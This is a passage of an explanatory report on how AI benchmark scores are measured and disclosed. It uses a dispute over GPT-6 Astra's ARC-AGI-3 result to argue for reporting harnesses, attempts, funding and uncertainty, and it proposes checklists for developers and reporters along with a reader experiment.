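For *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by an OpenAI model cut them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

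Only 16% of the 445 papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third compared the models with people. Just over half gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

The percentages are rough, since two experts who coded the same 46 papers had an average agreement of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may not represent the tests that make the news.

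Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability.
- Keep other skills from affecting the score.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task.
- Admit the limits of any reused material.
- Check whether models have already seen the questions.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Study the errors.
- Explain why the test measures the ability.

Their example for the third is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. They suggest that researchers publish the completed checklist with each benchmark and explain any item they skip.

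*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a September 2026 study, compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models to check whether the benchmarks were labeled accurately. If they were, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test would. But rankings often agreed as closely between tests of different abilities as between tests of the same ability. Safety tests with the same label often ranked the models differently. One bias test, often the only one companies report, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

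This makes a high score on one of the reasoning tests weaker evidence about reasoning in particular than the test's name implies. The tests aren't necessarily bad, though, because a model that reasons well may also know more.

Ulurmak and Kurban's *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that found problems with incentives, gaming and construct validity. Better test questions alone won't fix the problems with incentives and gaming.

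*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited how scores are reported rather than how tests are designed. Anka Reuel and one of her co-authors, Michael Hardy, are the Stanford researchers who criticised OpenAI's changes to its Astra figures. The audit covered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the developers had supplied none of these settings and the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them.

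Some of the gaps may exist because the team's databases missed settings that companies had put in footnotes. Missing data is a less likely explanation for the audit's other main finding, that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Readers therefore usually have nothing to check a score against. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

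### Four ways to publish more

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued that average scores hide where a system succeeds and fails, and called on researchers to publish detailed breakdowns and the result on every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes a standard for doing this, in which each record would contain the question, the test conditions, the model's answer and the score it received. To show that this is practical, the 2026 team built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

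Such records can settle arguments that an average score can't. Kasparov asked for something similar when he demanded Deep Blue's logs. To show that GPT-5.2's jump on LiveCodeBench Pro was less significant than it seemed, the reader needed to see which of the 15 problems each model had solved.

Evaluation Cards are meant for people who will never open those records. Software combines existing databases into one page per model or benchmark and flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, scores that only the developer has reported, and results that aren't comparable. The page also shows exactly which part of a benchmark each score comes from. For instance, it traces a claim that GPT-5 got 0.994 on MATH to the advanced questions in a smaller set called MATH-500. Reuel and colleagues chose automation because earlier schemes asked evaluators to fill in forms, and few did.

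After the Astra launch, ARC Prize promised to label every ARC-AGI-3 score with the harness that produced it. The label is only two words long and a reporter can copy it, though it can't show whether the benchmark's games are a good test.

But a label only helps where people see it. The summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* gives only one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model. In November it listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, the score with settings adapted for OpenAI's models. With the Standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Someone who copied the number from the table could unknowingly repeat September's mistake.

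### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the American standards agency NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft voluntary guide for evaluators. NIST has also shown how to calculate the uncertainty in benchmark scores, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most relevant advice on harnesses. The network, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, says evaluators should always mark every model's answers in the same way. They should decide whether to use the same prompts and settings as well based on what they want to know. Identical settings suit a test of the settings themselves,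 but a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model can do. Evaluators who adjust their methods along the way should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

That fits the Astra dispute well. But the network wrote its guide for outside evaluators, and it left out both AI agents and the interpretation of results. Most of the confusion about Astra arose later, when a company and then reporters put two numbers side by side. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter in requiring model evaluations to be reproducible, but that rule covers safety testing, not the scores in a launch post.

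### A list for developers

Nine facts would cover most of the avoidable confusion in the five main cases.

| What to state | A dispute it would have narrowed |
| --- | --- |
| Version of the test and set of questions | Whether GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on public ARC-AGI-3 games beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on semi-private ones |
| Who ran, graded and paid for the test | How far to trust the marks for GPT-4's bar exam essays, which two of the study's authors graded |
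| Harness and prompt | What Astra's 99.9% meant |
| Number of attempts, and which one counted | Whether OpenAI reran tests to get better figures for Astra |
| Cost | How much o3's 87.5% on the first ARC test was worth |
| Reference group | Whether GPT-4 was in the top 10% on the bar exam |
| Uncertainty | Whether Eugene Goostman's 10 judges out of 30 meant anything |
| Possible prior exposure | How much practice on similar puzzles raised ARC-AGI-2 scores |
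| Dated record of changed figures | What OpenAI altered in its Astra post, and why |

A reported score should identify the version of the model as well as the version of the test. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, admitted that the company had used different models for different benchmarks when it launched Llama 4 in 2025. Reports should also disclose who funded the test. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and that OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, kept this quiet until OpenAI had announced o3's score on it. OpenAI had promised not to train on the questions, but only verbally. The score may have been sound, but readers couldn't take the funding into account when it was announced.

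The number of attempts can change a score as much as a new model does. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each game, it will average 70% in one run. If it may retry every game it fails, it will average

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 91%.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. They disclosed this rule, so readers can allow for it instead of assuming that the 99% came from a single run.

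Reporting a confidence interval would have reduced part of the argument over OpenAI's altered figures. If FrontierMath's hardest tier had 41 questions, the 95% confidence interval around Fable 5.1's first score of 87.8% runs from about 74% to 95%, which includes both later figures. That interval describes how well the model would do on similar questions. Rerunning the same 41 questions should usually produce a smaller spread, so a careful report would specify which kind of uncertainty it gives.

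Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that he would like companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI has since come close to doing this for one number. In a footnote to its launch post, OpenAI explains that Sol's 5.5% on a hacking test reflects the test's limit of 300 turns, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. But OpenAI doesn't date the note or mention that the post had briefly shown the higher figure.

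Without a dated record, readers have to piece the history together from archived copies and each other's memories. A forum commenter, intenex, quoted OpenAI as estimating that Sol would score about 30% with Astra's harness. That estimate would have been very useful for comparing the two models, but OpenAI's footnote on the harness doesn't contain it, and readers can't easily find out whether OpenAI removed it, published it elsewhere or never wrote it.

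### A list for reporters

Reporters can't fix a company's disclosures, but they choose which number goes first and what stands next to it.

- **Compare scores only if the conditions match.** This would have stopped most of the trouble over Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%.
- **Say which people the AI beat.** This would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's claim about the bar exam.
- **Keep the condition in the same sentence as the score.** For GPT-4.5's Turing test pass, that means mentioning the persona.
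- **Copy figures from the tester's own results.** This would have kept the extra nine out of Astra's 99.9%. Even François Chollet posted 66% for the Standard harness, The Next Web noticed, when ARC Prize's table said 62.7%.
- **Name the organiser and its interest.** Readers of the Eugene Goostman stories needed to know that the organisers had also chosen how to score the judges' answers.
- **Report the score and the claim about intelligence separately.** Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived gave reporters nothing to check.
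- **Correct the old story as well as writing a new one.** A notice on The Next Web's follow-up about Astra would have reached people who never saw its later article.

### Disputes that would remain

Disclosure helps when people disagree because they lack a fact, but it helps less when they disagree about what a result means. In 2016, people knew that AlphaGo could only play Go and still disagreed about what its win meant. Releasing every log and setting would not resolve Tim Maudlin's objection that good answers alone never prove intelligence. Nor would it settle much of the argument about Astra and AGI, because Greg Brockman and Mike Knoop had the same scores. A company could narrow that argument a little by writing down its definition of AGI before the test, but others needn't accept the definition.

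Disclosure also depends on trust in whoever discloses, which is why Deep Blue's logs didn't satisfy every sceptic.

### "99.9%, up from 7.8%"

A newspaper could replace that headline claim with two sentences:

Under standard conditions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own settings, which let it keep its private reasoning from one move to the next.

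The 62.7% comes first because it can be fairly compared with the older model's 7.8%. Both models ran at their highest reasoning effort. The 99.9% appears without a comparison score because none would be as fair. A reporter who thinks OpenAI's settings are closer to ordinary use could put the 99.9% first, and both sentences would still be true.

The rewrite leaves out the cost, the human baseline and the other ten scores that ARC Prize published for Astra. Those details can go lower down. Buntz's launch-day headline fit in both the 62.7% and a near-perfect result "with custom adapter".

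The new version is still dramatic, so accuracy here would have cost the newspaper very little excitement.

### Objections to disclosure rules

Standard conditions can make a model look less capable than it is, which was OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3. A test that understates what a model can do may also leave people unprepared for misuse. These are reasons to publish a second score, labeled as using the developer's settings, alongside the standard one.

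Reporting two scores is more expensive than reporting one, however. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on the semi-private games add up to about $358,500 at retail prices. One run with each harness, at the effort settings that gave the best scores, would have cost about $45,000. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI but a large one for a small laboratory or a nonprofit tester. Requiring tests at every setting would favour rich companies, so one clearly labelled run under each condition seems a sensible minimum.

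Full disclosure can also leak test questions into training data and spoil the test. This is a serious objection to publishing every question and answer, but it hardly applies to the nine facts, because reporting who ran a test or how many questions it has doesn't reveal the questions themselves.

Testers could also give each private question a code and publish only whether each model got it right. That is enough to calculate uncertainty and see whether two models fail on the same questions. They could release the questions once they retire the test. Secrecy protects questions only partly. ARC Prize has to send its semi-private games to the companies whose models it tests, and admits that some may leak over time. It requires those companies not to keep the data, and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure. NIST has started a programme that tests models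 on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This protects the questions, but the public has to trust the tester.

Long caveats may go unread. OpenAI disclosed Astra's changed settings in a footnote, which some reporters missed. In a plain-text copy of OpenAI's table, the footnote mark can also run into the next number and turn Sol's 7.8% into 17.8%. The remedy is to put the one condition that changes the score's meaning, such as Astra's harness, beside the score and link to the rest.

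A reporting checklist may achieve little if nobody enforces it, because companies profit from flattering scores. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that this is why technical fixes alone won't solve the problems with benchmarks, and it points out that years of criticism haven't made companies rely on benchmarks any less in their marketing. Testers could enforce some reporting rules themselves. ARC Prize already controls who may display its "Verified" badge, and it could require anyone who uses the badge to name the harness next to the score.

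### Testing whether any of this works

The audits count what reports leave out, but they don't show that complete reports give readers more accurate beliefs. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists about the details they needed. The interviews are useful for designing a card but didn't test its effect. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on headlines are closer to such a test, but they changed the headlines' subject, not how a score was reported.

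A trial could randomly give people one of four versions of the Astra story:

- the original claim of "99.9%, up from 7.8%"
- the original claim, with the test conditions explained in the last paragraph
- the two rewritten sentences
- the original claim, with a link to a page listing all nine facts

Participants would then say how far the new model had beaten the old one under the same conditions. The answer is about 55 percentage points, so researchers could measure accuracy and wouldn't have to treat lower confidence in AI as an improvement. People who read only the original claim can't know the answer and would mostly say 92. The other three groups all have access to the facts, so the comparison among them is more interesting. If the people with the link did no better than those with the original claim, a full record would help specialists but not ordinary readers.

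Suppose that 30% answer correctly when the conditions come at the end and 40% when they come first. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about

7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

people in each group, or roughly 1,400 in all.

All participants should also read a second story in which the comparison between two models was fair from the start. If the rewritten version made people doubt that result too, it would have taught them to distrust all test scores rather than to read them better. Participants would then rate how capable they thought AI was and how much it worried them, since they could get the number right without changing either opinion.

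A similar trial could use journalists. Half would receive a press release that mentions the harness in its first sentence, and half would receive the same release with the harness mentioned in a footnote. Researchers would then count how many stories from each group mentioned it. This trial might matter more than the one with readers, because one reporter's choice affects everyone who reads the story.
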